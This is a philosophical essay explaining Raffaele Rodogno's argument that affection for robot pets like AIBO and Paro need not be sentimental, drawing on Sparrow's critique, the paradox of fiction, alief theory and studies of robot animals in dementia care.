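# Raffaele Rodogno's "Social robots, fiction, and sentimentality": emotional attachment to robot pets

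## The charge that loving a robot pet is sentimental

In *Social robots, fiction, and sentimentality* (2016), Raffaele Rodogno asks whether people who feel what looks like genuine affection for robot pets are being sentimental. He argues that they are not, because their affection can work like the feelings people have for fictional characters. He adds that even if the affection were sentimental, it would lack the vices he considers. He ends with a separate worry that artificial companions may displace valuable forms of life.

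Aarhus University's staff page lists Rodogno as an associate professor of philosophy. He has also written more generally on the emotions, including the book *In Defense of Shame* (2011) with Julien Deonna and Fabrice Teroni, which is listed on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers. The journal *Ethics and Information Technology* published his paper on robots online in August 2015 and in print in December 2016 (volume 18, issue 4, pages 257-268). It contributed to a debate that had begun in the same journal in 2002, when most robot pets were still toys.

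### Robot pets and their use in care

A social robot is built to interact with people in ways that invite social and emotional responses, and a robot pet is a social robot in animal form. The best-known early example is AIBO, a robot dog made by Sony. The philosopher Robert Sparrow described it in *The March of the Robot Dogs* (2002), drawing on Sony's publicity. AIBO had senses of touch, hearing, sight and balance. It could walk, shake hands, chase a ball and dance, and the latest version at the time responded to as many as 50 spoken commands. Its programming included "drives" such as fear and the need to recharge. It also displayed six "emotions", including happiness, anger and surprise, by wagging its tail, moving its body or changing the colour and shape of its eyes. The way its owner treated it affected its later behaviour, so that, according to Sony, no two AIBOs were alike.

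Few buyers can have taken AIBO, Sony's robot dog, for a living one. It had a plastic shell and a mechanical gait, and Sony sold a carry bag for it. Sparrow suspected that most of the roughly 90,000 people who had bought one by the time he was writing thought they were getting a clever toy. But Sony's publicity denied that AIBO was a toy and called it "a true companion with real emotions and instincts". AIBO is still on sale, at between $1,500 and $3,000 according to Salon (2026), which quotes an owner whose robot walks into walls but is "learning more and more every day".

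Paro, a robot shaped like a baby seal, has the more specific purpose of replacing pet therapy in retirement homes and hospitals, as Dumouchel (2017) explains in *Of Objects and Affect*. Many such robots imitate the trained animals that visit people with dementia to calm them. Krasniansky (2019) writes in *What are Emotional Companion Robots* that they offer emotional soothing and a constant presence. Paro responds to the people around it, and carers adapt its use to the resident. A one-day Danish training course recommends using it as an activity for one person or a group, or as a targeted therapy to rouse people, settle them, or stimulate memory and language.

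More than 80 per cent of Danish nursing homes have bought a Paro robot seal, according to *Playfulness and disruptions* (Felding, Teupen and colleagues, 2025), which takes the figure from a 2019 paper. The figure does not show how often residents spend time with the robot. A Paro costs about $6,000, while the robotic cats and dogs sold as Joy for All cost $110 to $130, cheap enough for a resident to have one of their own. These simpler pets have touch sensors on the head, cheeks, stomach and back, and a light sensor on the head. They bark, meow or purr and have a heartbeat, but they cannot walk. When someone strokes them, the dog may move its head and tail, and the cat may lift a paw.

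There is some evidence that such robots help. Felding and colleagues cite a trial, which randomised participants in groups, where Paro helped to manage behavioural and psychological symptoms of dementia, although its effect varied a good deal between people and in the same person over time. They also cite reviewers who found promising effects on loneliness, depression and quality of life but called for sounder studies. These findings do not settle the ethical question, because Sparrow had already conceded that robots might make people feel better.

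### Sparrow's argument

*The March of the Robot Dogs* appeared in volume 4, issue 4 of *Ethics and Information Technology* (pages 305-318). Sparrow was responding to the suggestion, then popular with robot makers and journalists, that robot pets could keep lonely older people company. He has no quarrel with robots as entertainment. His concern is with what he calls "ersatz companions", devices designed to stand in for a significant social or emotional relationship, and Rodogno later adopts the word "ersatz" for the same technology. The argument has four steps:

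1. The owner of a robot pet benefits significantly only by mistaking it, consciously or unconsciously, for a real animal.
2. Keeping up this mistake requires sentimentality of a morally deplorable kind.
3. Such sentimentality breaches a weak duty that people owe to themselves, the duty to see the world accurately.
4. It is therefore unethical to design or manufacture robots that presuppose or encourage the mistake.

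Rodogno takes sentimentality to mean misrepresenting the world in order to indulge in certain feelings. Someone who keeps seeing a vicious dog as gentle because they enjoy doting on it is being sentimental. A false belief alone is not enough, so someone who simply misjudges the temper of a neighbour's dog is mistaken but not sentimental.

Sparrow supports the first step by asking what people get from real animals. Stroking an animal can lower blood pressure. In some studies, pet owners are less lonely than other people in similar circumstances, partly because a dog gives its owner a reason to go out and something to talk about with strangers. But he puts more weight on companionship, which he thinks requires two parties who each have experiences. A robot cannot share a walk with its owner as a dog can, because robots do not have experiences, at least for the foreseeable future. Virtues towards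 animals also depend on the animal having experiences. A person who runs into a burning house to save a dog may be brave, while a person who does it for a stereo looks foolhardy, and Sparrow thinks we could judge the rescuer of a robot dog to be foolhardy too.

Rodogno accepts that robots with soft bodies, warmth and artificial fur might one day evoke the same range of feelings as real animals. They also need no feeding and can be switched off when the family goes on holiday. He doubts that this convenience is purely a benefit, because an animal's demands are much of what attaches its owner to it, and designers who program a robot to act sulky when neglected are restoring some of the inconvenience. Still, he allows that a robot might be some people's only chance to experience anything like the joys of a pet.

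Sparrow argues that the robot's lack of feeling matters even if the owner feels the same as before, because the value of a feeling depends on the relationship it comes from and on whether its object is suitable. He thinks romantic love for an animal, for example, does not improve a person's life, however happy it makes them. On his account, the suitable feelings towards a robot are those one could have towards a car, a wristwatch or an antique settee. Some grief at losing such a thing is understandable. A family might mourn a robot that had been in the house while the children grew up, but Sparrow thinks they would be mourning the memories it prompted, not the robot itself.

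Affection for a pet is normally reciprocal, in that owners are touched by a dog's welcome because they think the dog is glad. Sparrow also infers that people could love a robot in this way only if they believed that it loved them back. He knows that most owners would say, if asked, that their robot pet is a machine. But if they really do love it as they would love an animal, he concludes, they must subconsciously hold mistaken beliefs.

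This part of the argument is the most open to objection. Sparrow offers no separate evidence of the subconscious beliefs, such as what owners do when the robot breaks down or when they have to choose between it and a living animal. He infers the beliefs from the affection, which works only if people cannot feel this kind of affection without them. The claim about suitable objects does not have this weakness, because a feeling could be wasted on a robot even if the person who had it was under no illusion. But that feeling would be harder to call a delusion, which is what the duty to see the world accurately forbids.

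### Why the duty is weak and the makers are to blame

Sparrow calls the duty weak because he accepts that self-deception is sometimes good for people, and perhaps even virtuous. He gives the example of people who overrate their abilities and perform better at various tasks. He thinks the duty applies when a delusion leads someone to spend time and energy on a worthless relationship. Even then, he writes that finding happiness with a robot may be "foolish or misguided", but that calling it unethical is perhaps over-dramatic.

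An owner who is deluded about a robot fails, at most, in a duty to themselves, but a company that copies animal behaviour precisely so that customers will form attachments based on false beliefs helps to deceive other people. Sparrow leaves open whether any designer actually intended this, although he notes that some of the advertising suggests it and that companies face strong commercial pressure to make the robots as engaging as possible. Even without that intention, he thinks, selling a robot may be unethical if the maker can foresee that customers will become deluded. He applies much the same standard to families. A relative may give an older person a robot as they might give a television or a spinning top, but they do wrong if they hope, intend or foresee that the person will treat it as a real pet.

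To illustrate the wrong, Sparrow imagines connecting aged grandparents to an "experience machine", a virtual reality so convincing that they believe they are going to balls and skiing downhill while they lie in a drab nursing home room. He says few people would find this acceptable, even if the grandparents learned the truth and preferred to stay connected. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because the machine replaces a person's whole life with a simulation, whereas someone with a robot seal in their lap can still see the room, the staff and the seal's charging cable. The two cases share an intention to deceive, so the comparison helps Sparrow only where a maker or relative has that intention, or where the owner really is deceived.

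Another objection is that robots might replace human company. Sparrow already thought it perverse to answer the isolation of older people with machines when society could give them more opportunities to meet others. *In The Hands Of Machines* (Sparrow and Sparrow, 2006) extends the point to aged care as a whole, arguing that if robots were introduced, economic pressure would almost certainly lead to less human contact. This objection does not depend on sentimentality, because residents who knew exactly what Paro was would still be worse off if it replaced a visitor.

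### Blackford's reply and the two points of dispute

The first reply Rodogno discusses came ten years later, in the philosopher Russell Blackford's *Robots and reality* (2012). Blackford grants Sparrow that we commonly think there is something seriously defective in a life lived in ignorance of important but unpalatable truths. But he adds that some misapprehension of reality may also be necessary for a person's health and success, and he finds it unclear how strictly morality should require us to seek the truth. He compares fondness for robot pets to the minor sentimentality that people already indulge in from day to day, and recommends leniency towards it.

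This reply challenges step 3. Sparrow himself called the duty weak, and if it permits an inflated opinion of one's own talents, it is not obvious why it should rule out fondness for a robot dog. Sparrow would have to answer that the relationship is worthless and takes up time that could go to something better. That may be true of a person who neglects friends for a robot, but it is much less convincing for someone who strokes one for half an hour in the afternoon.

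If we are lenient with owners in this way, we still treat them as having made a forgivable mistake, without establishing whether an owner who knows the pet is a machine has made one. Such leniency also does little to clear the makers, since a small self-indulgence that we would excuse in a customer can look worse when a company plans its sales around it.

Felding and colleagues, drawing on five months of fieldwork in a Danish nursing home, point out that an observer often cannot tell whether a resident with dementia is playing with the robot as if it were alive or believes that it is. A resident who sincerely believes that the robot cat is real has a false belief, but hardly one adopted to enjoy certain feelings, so "sentimental" fits badly. In *Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots*, Sparrow has since argued that acting out good behaviour towards a robot is at best morally neutral,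 except in the rare circumstance where a person could be forgiven for mistaking it for a real animal or person. That exception excuses the resident but not the people who supplied the robot, who may be deceiving someone with little ability to find out the truth.

A critic can therefore resist Sparrow's argument in two ways. The first is to deny that affection for a robot pet involves sentimentality. If it doesn't, owners breach no duty to perceive the world accurately, and makers don't encourage delusion merely by inviting affection. The second, which Blackford takes, is to accept that the affection is sentimental but deny that this makes it wrong. Rodogno tries both, starting with the first. His main evidence is that people weep for characters in novels and films without believing that those characters exist.

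## Why feelings for a robot may resemble feelings for a fictional character

Rodogno's defence of robot owners starts from a puzzle that philosophers of art call the paradox of fiction. People seem to feel real emotions for characters they do not believe exist, although emotion seems to require that belief. The puzzle comes from a 1975 exchange between Colin Radford and Michael Weston, *How Can We Be Moved by the Fate of Anna Karenina?*

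Radford begins with ordinary life. Suppose a man tells you a harrowing story about his sister over a drink, and then admits that he has no sister. You can no longer feel harrowed, though you may be embarrassed at having believed him. Radford infers that we can be moved by someone's plight only if we believe that something terrible has happened, or may well happen, to a real person. Yet readers pity Anna Karenina, the heroine of Tolstoy's novel, while knowing that she never lived. This gives three claims:

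1. Readers feel real emotions, such as pity, for Anna Karenina.
2. To feel such an emotion for someone, a person must believe that they exist or once existed.
3. Readers do not believe that Anna Karenina ever existed.

Any two of these claims can be true together, but all three cannot, so a solution has to reject or weaken at least one.

A robot pet raises much the same puzzle. Imagine a care-home resident, Inger, who knows that Paro, the robot seal, is a machine. She strokes it, it makes a plaintive noise, and she says that it is sad. She seems to pity it, but pity seems to require believing that Paro is unhappy, and she doesn't believe that. Sentimentality requires misrepresentation, so whether Inger is sentimental depends on how we explain her pity.

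### Four explanations of the reader's pity

Samuel Taylor Coleridge's phrase "willing suspension of disbelief" suggests that claim 3 is false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Paradox of Fiction* groups it with other theories that a novel or film makes its audience weakly or partly believe in its characters. If that is right, then while Paro is in her lap, Inger half believes that it is sad. This would support Sparrow's claim that loving owners are subconsciously mistaken.

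Radford rejects it because of how audiences behave. Small children at a pantomime shout warnings to Jack when the giant comes, and the bolder ones try to get on the stage. Adults who watch Tybalt kill Mercutio in *Romeo and Juliet* stay in their seats and weep. Radford accepts that they avoid reminding themselves that it is only a play, but he thinks they never stop being aware of it. Kendall Walton makes a similar point about Charles, an imaginary cinemagoer who watches a green slime ooze towards the camera. If Charles even suspected that the slime was real, he would think of calling the police. Similarly, if Inger half believed that Paro was suffering, she might ask for a vet or protest when a carer switched it off. If she never does anything like this, there is little reason to think she has a hidden belief that it suffers.

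Walton denies claim 1. He compares Charles to a child who runs away screaming when his father pretends to be a monster, then comes back for more. Charles's heart may pound, but he is afraid only in make-believe, and Walton calls his actual state "quasi-fear". Real fear would come from believing that the slime was dangerous, whereas quasi-fear comes from a belief about what is true in the fiction. Similarly, Inger knows that Paro is sad in a game where it counts as a living seal, and this knowledge produces quasi-pity without any false belief about the robot.

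Rodogno set out to explain affection that appears genuine, and Walton's theory seems to turn it into something else. But the philosopher Alex Neill points out that Walton accepts that Charles, the moviegoer in his example, really is moved, and denies only that the feeling is fear. Noël Carroll, a philosopher of film, has a more damaging objection. He argues that if his own fear at films were pretended, he could have chosen to remain unmoved by *The Exorcist* and could have worked himself into a fright at *The Brain from Planet Arous*, but he could do neither. Similarly, an owner who winces when a robot dog falls downstairs has not decided to wince.

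Carroll and Peter Lamarque deny claim 2 instead. They hold that a thought can cause an emotion even if we don't believe it. Murray Smith, who shares this view, asks us to imagine gripping the blade of a sharp knife while someone pulls it away. Anyone who shudders does so without believing that their hand has been cut. Weston's reply to Radford supports this approach, since he argues that belief might be necessary for responding to a factual report but not to a play. On this account, Inger's pity is real, and the thought of a sad seal is enough to cause it.

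The encyclopedia suggests that this theory's biggest problem is explaining why a mere thought should move us when we know that nobody has suffered. That is a serious gap in a theory of emotion, but it matters less for a defence of Inger. She is sentimental only if she misrepresents Paro, and she can have a thought about Paro without misrepresenting it.

Radford's own answer is that our feelings for characters are real but irrational. In effect he weakens claim 2, so that we can have the emotion without the belief, but need the belief for the emotion to make sense. He concludes that being moved by fiction "involves us in inconsistency and so incoherence". He compares it to the little jump tennis players give when they see their shot heading into the net, as if to lift the ball over, although they know jumping has no effect. Inger's pity would be like the jump, because it conflicts with what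 she still knows about Paro.

So only the suspension-of-disbelief theory implies that Inger has a false belief about the robot, and according to the encyclopedia, that theory seems to have fewer and fewer defenders.

### How Rodogno applies this to robots

Rodogno argues that if people can, without paradox, respond emotionally to characters they explicitly represent as imaginary, then they can also feel real affection for a robot pet without misrepresenting it. Such affection would not be sentimental, because sentimentality requires misrepresentation. The argument requires only that Inger, like Tolstoy's readers, can be moved while keeping an accurate view of what is in front of her, so Paro does not have to be a work of fiction.

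According to Kusano's (2022) Japanese research note on treating social robots as fictions, *ソーシャルロボット倫理へのフィクション論的アプローチ*, Rodogno holds that people respond to fiction in a "non-serious" cognitive mode, in which their emotions are genuine but disconnected from their other beliefs. Other philosophers call such states "offline", meaning that we use largely the same mental processes as in real life, but without their usual effects on what we infer and do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotional Responses to Fiction* explains this idea, which would account for why people watching *Romeo and Juliet* don't challenge Tybalt to a duel.

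Kusano suggests that people normally deal with robots in this non-serious mode and switch to a serious one when there is a threat or someone has to take the blame. Inger might say that Paro is sad, for example, but call a technician if its battery began to smoke. The comparison with fiction is imperfect, because Inger acts on her feelings when she strokes the robot, while a reader can do nothing for Anna. But a child who rocks a doll also acts, and we do not conclude that the child thinks it is alive. Behaviour that makes sense only if the robot can suffer would count against Rodogno, especially if the owner gives something up, such as a family dinner, so that the robot will not be lonely.

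The non-serious mode places Rodogno closest to Lamarque and Carroll. He also has a fallback in case Radford is right that our feelings for characters are irrational. As Kusano reports it, Rodogno argues that such irrationality does no harm in fiction, so it may do no harm with robots. This is a good answer to anyone who objects to irrationality in itself, since few people would tell a reader to stop crying over Anna Karenina.

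This fallback is less secure if the irrationality is harmless in fiction for particular reasons, since those reasons may not apply to robots. Kusano suggests that fiction can benefit us, for example when fear at a horror story makes us think again about human existence, and that people who know they are dealing with fiction can correct their reactions when it matters. Inger has that knowledge too, so the fallback applies to her, but it would not apply to someone who could not make the correction.

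One of Radford's remarks is awkward for the comparison. He says that a man whose car has been stolen and wrecked does not feel anything for the car, "unless he is a sentimentalist", yet he denies that tears for Mercutio are always sentimental. He therefore treats feeling for a machine differently from feeling for a character. Rodogno could reply that a car does not portray anything, whereas Paro portrays a seal, and Inger pities that seal. This seems to me the natural reply, but it requires the robot to work as a kind of representation for the person stroking it.

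### Three doubts about the comparison

Mizukami (2020), in *Conceptual engineering for ethics of social robots*, develops Rodogno's argument by treating social robots as "props", Walton's word for objects that guide a game of make-believe. A child playing with a rag doll imagines that the doll itself is a baby. Designers set the rules of the game with a robot by building a machine that seems to act for itself, so nobody has to announce them. Mizukami is mainly concerned with responsibility. Some philosophers want to extend the concept of moral agency to robots, but this makes it unclear whether to blame a person or a machine when something goes wrong. If a robot is an agent only within a game, people are still to blame.

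Kusano doubts that users are playing a game. On Kusano's reading of Walton, players must consciously understand that they are playing, so a community that believes a myth is not engaging with fiction, however much the myth leads its members to imagine. Kusano sees no evidence yet that users think of their interactions with robots as similar to a child's game with a doll, and says that applying Walton's theory to them requires support from psychological studies.

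Mizukami could answer that Walton allows people to accept the rules of a game tacitly. Carroll, however, doubts that someone could play a game of make-believe while completely unaware of it. Rodogno can avoid this dispute because, if a thought can move us without our believing it, it does not matter whether Inger would describe herself as pretending, so long as she does not think that Paro is alive.

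Kusano also points out that a robot, unlike Anna Karenina, physically exists, and that people would rightly fear it if it ran amok. Kusano therefore limits the paradox to social emotions, such as trust and gratitude, and bases it on the robot's mind rather than its existence. Users have real social emotions towards robots, and such emotions seem to require believing that the robot has mental states, but users do not believe this.

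Some evidence supports the first and last of these claims. Kusano cites an experiment by Ono and Sakamoto in which a robot joined a conversation between two people and agreed or disagreed with them. People moved more and came closer to the robot when it agreed with them. When it treated the two unequally, some scolded it, and their impressions of each other also got worse. But Kusano thinks that when a robot does something bad, people find and fix the cause, and that they would no more forgive a repaired robot than a repaired clock.

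The robot's physical presence changes the puzzle but does not rule out Rodogno's solution. Actors are physically present too, and an audience can pity the dying Mercutio even though the actor playing him is healthy.

Kusano's most serious doubt is about the boundary between fiction and the rest of life. Kusano draws on Ishida's theory that two mental functions compete when we watch a film. One immerses us in the story, and the other keeps track of its background, such as the fact that the monster is a special effect. If a camera strays into the shot, the second takes over and we stop being immersed. A robot that malfunctions or keeps repeating itself can have the same effect. But a novel's printed words and a film's screen also separate the story from the world around it at all times, whereas a robot moves about among people with no such barrier. Kusano says that a robot that could hide what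 it was would be like a fiction disguised as a documentary.

Rodogno's argument requires that the user be able to return to the thought that the robot is a machine. Inger can do so when Paro needs charging, or when a carer tells her how it works. Kusano would go further and encourage people to regard robots as fictions and criticise them as they criticise films. By that standard, a robot so lifelike that people can't remember what it is would be a flawed work. Kusano hopes that such criticism would also help people resist companies that might, for example, slip advertisements into a robot's intimate conversation, but admits having no answer to the worry that people might then start to see one another as fictions too.

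The robot's design matters as well as its owner's attitude. In a doctoral thesis on the foundations of social robot ethics, Mizukami distinguishes the games that a designer authorises from unofficial games that users find natural, and argues that designers have a duty to assess these unofficial games. A company could not defend a robot seal just by printing "this is a robot" on the box if it was clear that many users would still treat the seal as alive.

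### What residents with dementia believe

Inger is an easy case because she knows what Paro is. Many of the people who use robot pets have dementia, and some of them do not know that the animals are robots. Persson, Thunman and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic misinformation in dementia care*, observed residents and care workers with robot animals and found that residents approached them as living beings, as objects or as something in between. The research took place in five Swedish care homes, according to the editorial *Sociology of emotion and affect*. Ethical guidelines called for staff to introduce the animals as robots, but the care workers followed residents' emotional cues and let the residents decide what the animals were.

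Several residents left open whether the robot was real and cuddled it "as if" it were, much as children play with dolls or stuffed animals. Residents who thought it was real did not necessarily treat it differently from those who thought it was fake. This is close to what Rodogno's argument predicts, and it makes affectionate behaviour alone poor evidence that someone falsely believes the robot is real. But some residents became angry because they felt staff had manipulated them into playing with a fake animal. They resemble the listener in Radford's example who learns that the sister does not exist. Nobody reacts like that when told that Anna Karenina is a fictional character, so these residents had not been responding to the robot as fiction.

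Other research suggests that mistaken beliefs about robot pets are not rare. For *Robot Dilemmas*, Redmalm, Iversen and colleagues interviewed care workers in depth and visited nursing homes, and they report that residents often misperceived robot cats. *Impacts of Low-cost Robotic Pets for Older Adults and People With Dementia*, a review of research on the cheaper Joy for All pets, also found that some participants with dementia took them for real animals. Neither finding shows what proportion of residents hold such beliefs, and care workers may sometimes mistake residents' play for belief.

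Customer reviews have the same limitation. *The Usability and Impact of a Low-Cost Pet Robot for Older Adults* analysed 1,327 reviews of a robot cat, and 500 of them (38 per cent) fell under the theme of meaningful activities, which included brushing the cat, talking to it and sleeping with it. One reviewer's father named the cat Fluffy, meowed back at it and laughed. He may have thought the cat was alive or just been enjoying the joke.

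Staff can make the difference between the two harder to see. The review of Joy for All pets advises carers to introduce them as robots, which gives residents something like the boundary that Kusano finds missing. But the care professionals in *The ethics of pet robots in dementia care settings* often described going along with a resident's reality and talking as if the pet were a real animal, because they gave the resident's wellbeing more weight than the risk of deception. That may be kind, but it removes one way for an unsure resident to find out what the robot is.

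Martens and Hildebrand (2021), in *Dementia care, robot pets, and aliefs*, offer an explanation that does not rely on make-believe. They note that even cognitively healthy adults who understand how robots work often treat a robot pet as though it had genuine emotions. They think the philosopher Tamar Gendler's concept of alief explains this better than the view, suggested by Sparrow's argument, that such people hold contradictory beliefs and are deceiving themselves. An alief is an automatic emotional and behavioural response to how something appears. For example, someone on a glass platform above a canyon may tremble while being quite sure that the glass will hold. The trembling is not a belief that the glass will break, and it cannot be true or false.

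If Inger's response to Paro is an alief, she can believe that it is a machine and still respond to its cry as she would to an animal's. She would not be deceiving herself, so she would not be sentimental in Rodogno's sense. This also answers Kusano's doubt about whether users know they are pretending, because an alief does not involve pretending. But the reason for Rodogno's conclusion would then be different, since Inger's pity would come more from reflex than from anything like reading a novel. And the explanation does not resolve the case of a resident who sincerely believes the seal is alive, because that resident has a false belief as well as an automatic response.

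Martens and Hildebrand argue that aliefs carry risks of their own, which carers should consider. One possible risk follows from the definition. If a response does not depend on belief, correcting the belief may not stop it, so a resident who becomes distressed when Paro cries may stay distressed after a nurse explains that it is a machine. In that case, honesty with residents would prevent deception but not this kind of harm.

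Under each of these accounts, an owner could still misrepresent the world for the sake of a feeling. Someone might know what a robot dog is, enjoy doting on it, and gradually persuade themselves that it misses them when they go out. The comparison with fiction does not excuse this. Rodogno's second line of argument is meant for such cases.

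## If the affection is sentimental, what is wrong with it

Suppose Inger, the care-home resident who knows that Paro is a machine, starts telling herself that it misses her at night, because she enjoys the thought. She is then misrepresenting the world to indulge a feeling, which makes her sentimental by Rodogno's definition, and the comparison with fiction doesn't change that. Rodogno grants for the sake of argument that some affection for robot pets is like this, and asks what would be wrong with it.

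Inger's mistake breaches Sparrow's duty to see the world accurately. But that duty is weak, so a critic needs to show that sentimentality involves something worse. Philosophers have proposed several further faults, and Rodogno cites some of their work.

### The case against sentimental people

Rodogno takes his definition of sentimentality from Mary Midgley's *Brutality and Sentimentality* (1979), in which she defends people who care about animals. Midgley argues that the charge of sentimentality depends on a person's motives and reasons for concern, and cannot be established just by pointing to the class of sentient beings they care about. This does not fully protect Inger, because a robot seal is not sentient, but it does suggest that we should ask why she dotes on Paro before we criticise her.

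Robert Solomon (1990) lists the usual complaints about sentimentality, including Midgley's suggestion that it leads to brutality. It is not obvious how affection for a robot seal could do this, but Mark Jefferson (1983) offers a mechanism in *What is Wrong With Sentimentality?*. He argues that sentimental people imagine the thing they love as sweet, vulnerable and blameless. To maintain this picture, they often have to invent further fictions about whatever the loved thing deals with, and so come to caricature something else as deserving hatred.

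Inger's affection for Paro might lead her to decide that a carer who shuts it in a cupboard is heartless, or that a company that makes something so sweet must be trustworthy. But Jefferson was not much worried about people who dote on pets. He thought that customers of poodle parlours might have a warped view of their dogs without causing alarm, and that sentimentality about other people or countries was more dangerous. Being sentimental about a robot seal in a care home seems more like being sentimental about a poodle.

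Kieran (2016), in *Sentiment and Sentimentality*, reports that Midgley also charges sentimentality with leaving people unable to deal with the world. Those who expect everyone to be innocent and kind are easy to fool and are baffled when people behave badly. This could be a problem for a child who learned about dogs from a robot that never bites. But Inger has spent a lifetime among real animals and people, and Paro is unlikely to make her forget what they are like.

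Kieran also quotes Oscar Wilde's complaint that a sentimentalist wants "the luxury of an emotion without paying for it". This charge fits robot pets better than the others do, because some people want them to avoid the burdens of a real pet. UnHerd's *Robo dogs are man's best fiend* (2026) quotes commenters who are delighted by a dog that needs no food or exercise and does not die after a dozen years. A healthy person who wants a dog's devotion but will not take one for a walk does look a little like Wilde's sentimentalist. But if Inger cannot look after a dog, she is not avoiding a burden she could have taken on.

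Solomon also mentions Michael Tanner's objection that sentimental people indulge their feelings when they should be doing something. Inger probably has nothing she ought to be doing for anyone else while she strokes Paro. But her son might see a photograph of her with the seal in her lap, find it touching, and put off his next visit. Tanner's objection would then apply more to him than to her, even though he may never have touched the robot.

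### Shallow and false emotions

In *Sound Sentiments*, David Pugmire argues that the fault lies in the emotion itself. In his view, sentimental people cultivate an emotion for its own sake when it should be a response to the world, so that it "becomes a drug". He gives the example of Anne Frank, whose diary contains fear and hints of despair. Fictionalised accounts make her constantly cheerful, which comforts the audience but misrepresents her situation. He also discusses narcissism, which begins when people start to attend more to their own concern for a thing than to the thing itself.

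The comparison with a drug partly fits Paro, since care staff use it to calm people or rouse them, but people play music for the same reasons. Inger may be narcissistic if she mostly enjoys how tender she is being, but not if the seal's cries and movements absorb her. A kitten would draw her attention back to itself by needing something, whereas a robot does this only to the extent that its designers built it to.

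Pugmire holds that for an emotion to be profound, the world must match what the person thinks about it. By that test, Inger's love for a robot seal that she thinks of as missing her is not profound. Pugmire gives the example of a man who is dismayed when it rains on the car he is polishing. His dismay is not profound either, but we do not think he has a bad character.

A more exact account of false emotion comes from Ronald de Sousa's half of *Emotional Truth* (2002), a symposium by de Sousa and Adam Morton. Each emotion, he argues, sets a standard for its own appropriateness, which he calls its formal object. The formal object of fear is the dangerous. An emotion E about a target t can then go right in two ways:

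- E is satisfied if and only if t exists.
- E is successful if and only if t actually fits E's formal object.

De Sousa identifies emotional truth with success. Fear of monsters is not satisfied, because there are no monsters, but it may be successful, because a monster would be dangerous. Fear of spiders may be satisfied but not successful, since spiders exist but are often harmless.

On this account, the verdict on Inger's pity depends on what she pities when Paro cries. If she pities the machine, her pity is satisfied but unsuccessful, because the machine exists but does not suffer. If she pities the seal that the machine portrays, her pity is unsatisfied but may be successful. Mikko Salmela (2014) requires both a correct evaluation and a real object or situation, so on that view her pity is false in either case.

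A false emotion need not be a vice, however. De Sousa borrows an example from the Chinese philosopher Mencius, in which someone sees a child about to fall into a well. A witness who is unmoved has a false emotion, and this matters because the child needs help. But when Inger pities a machine, her pity need not deprive anyone of help.

Kieran denies that sentimentality is always a fault. He argues that its rosy pictures are no worse than other biases in ordinary thinking, and that it seems broadly rational to have them when they are good for us. He also thinks that sentimental works of art can renew our attachments. Paro might do something similar for a resident who strokes it and begins to talk about people she has not mentioned for years. Kieran's argument is a weaker defence of a company that profits when customers persuade themselves that its product loves them.

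### How Rodogno's conclusion changed

In a 2014 conference version of his argument, which focused on older people and robots such as Paro, Rodogno concluded that sentimentality can be harmless and is only sometimes a vice, and that when it is a vice, something other than the sentimentality makes it one. In the 2016 article, he concludes that none of the other kinds of badness he examines is at issue with robot pets.

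These conclusions are compatible, because the first is about sentimentality in general and the second is about robot pets. But the later one is bolder, since the conference paper allows that a robot owner's sentimentality could be vicious, while the article comes close to ruling this out for the vices it considers. The article seems right about Inger, but less clearly right about the healthy buyer who wants a devoted pet that doesn't need walks.

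It may also seem wrong about her son. Rodogno could reply, in line with the conference paper, that the son's fault is neglecting his mother, which would be just as bad if he did it out of laziness. Midgley says something similar about the assumption that people who love animals must be neglecting human beings. If they are, she writes, that is "a separate offence", which they could commit just as easily by loving the wrong human being.

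### Whether kindness to a robot shows good character

Even if affection for a robot need not show bad character, Sparrow argues in his 2020 paper on virtue and vice that it generally cannot show good character. He thinks cruelty to a robot, however, can show bad character. He begins with a video in which a man kicks Spot, a robot dog made by Boston Dynamics, to demonstrate its balance. Many commenters felt sorry for the robot or called the kick cruel. Sparrow also imagines a man who is polite to his white robot butler but swears at his black one and beats it. He suspects that many people will find this racist and wrong, even though neither robot feels anything.

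Sparrow argues that only a cruel person would take pleasure in "torturing" a robot, so the act reveals a vice whatever happens afterwards. He avoids relying on the common explanation that people who mistreat robots will go on to mistreat animals and other people, because researchers still disagree about whether enjoying violent fantasies changes how people behave. That explanation resembles Kant's view that cruelty to animals leads to cruelty to humans.

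He does not think the same of someone who pats a robot dog every day, takes it for walks and speaks to it kindly. One reason is that we judge a failed attempt at murder to be nearly as bad as murder, but give little credit for a failed attempt to help, especially one that could never have worked. His other reason comes from Aristotle, who held that every virtue requires practical wisdom, including some knowledge of how the world works. A wise person knows that a robot cannot benefit from kindness, whereas cruelty does not require wisdom.

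Sparrow says he has not formally tested how widely people share his intuitions, though audiences at his talks often seem to share them. His argument also applies most clearly to owners who are trying to benefit the robot. Before Inger began to deceive herself, she stroked Paro without thinking that it benefited, just as a grandfather may pour imaginary tea for a doll. Neither of them lacks practical wisdom. Sparrow could still call their behaviour morally neutral, because being sensible about a doll is different from being kind to it.

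Sparrow also concedes a point that brings him closer to Rodogno than he was in 2002. A person who winces when someone kicks a robot dog may be responding to what the robot represents, in which case the wince shows concern for dogs and is evidence of a kind disposition. Sparrow limits this concession to immediate emotional responses. He is suspicious of people who seek out representations to enjoy their own reactions, and he finds it difficult to see how patting a robot dog could express affection for real dogs. Yet a resident who has had to give up her dog, and who talks about him while she strokes a robot, seems to be expressing affection for a real dog.

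### What a society might lose

Rodogno's remaining worry is that if ersatz companions became common, we might lose valuable, self-defining forms of life. This worry does not depend on anyone having a bad character.

An example in one of Midgley's footnotes helps show what this could mean. She describes the mahouts of Burma and Sri Lanka, who spent their lives with the elephants they used in the timber trade. A mahout treated and spoke of his elephant as a personal friend, and when there was trouble, he handled the elephant as one might handle a temperamental but basically benevolent uncle. If tractors had replaced the elephants, nobody would have been deluded about the tractors, and the timber would still have reached its buyers, but there would have been no more mahouts.

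Sparrow's 2002 argument gives no grounds for objecting to such a change, because it concerns owners who delude themselves. Rodogno's worry applies even if every owner sees the robot for what it is and has good reasons for buying it, because the loss would come from the combined effect of many such choices.

Daniel Russell, in *Happiness for Humans* (2012), offers one way to understand what makes a form of life self-defining. He argues that happiness is a life of activity, inseparable from the particular people, pursuits and places that make us who we are. The activities that matter most depend on things we do not fully control. Someone whose spouse dies or loses interest has to rethink what they can do in the world, much as they would after losing a limb. In this sense, a form of life defines us if losing it would change who we are as well as how we feel.

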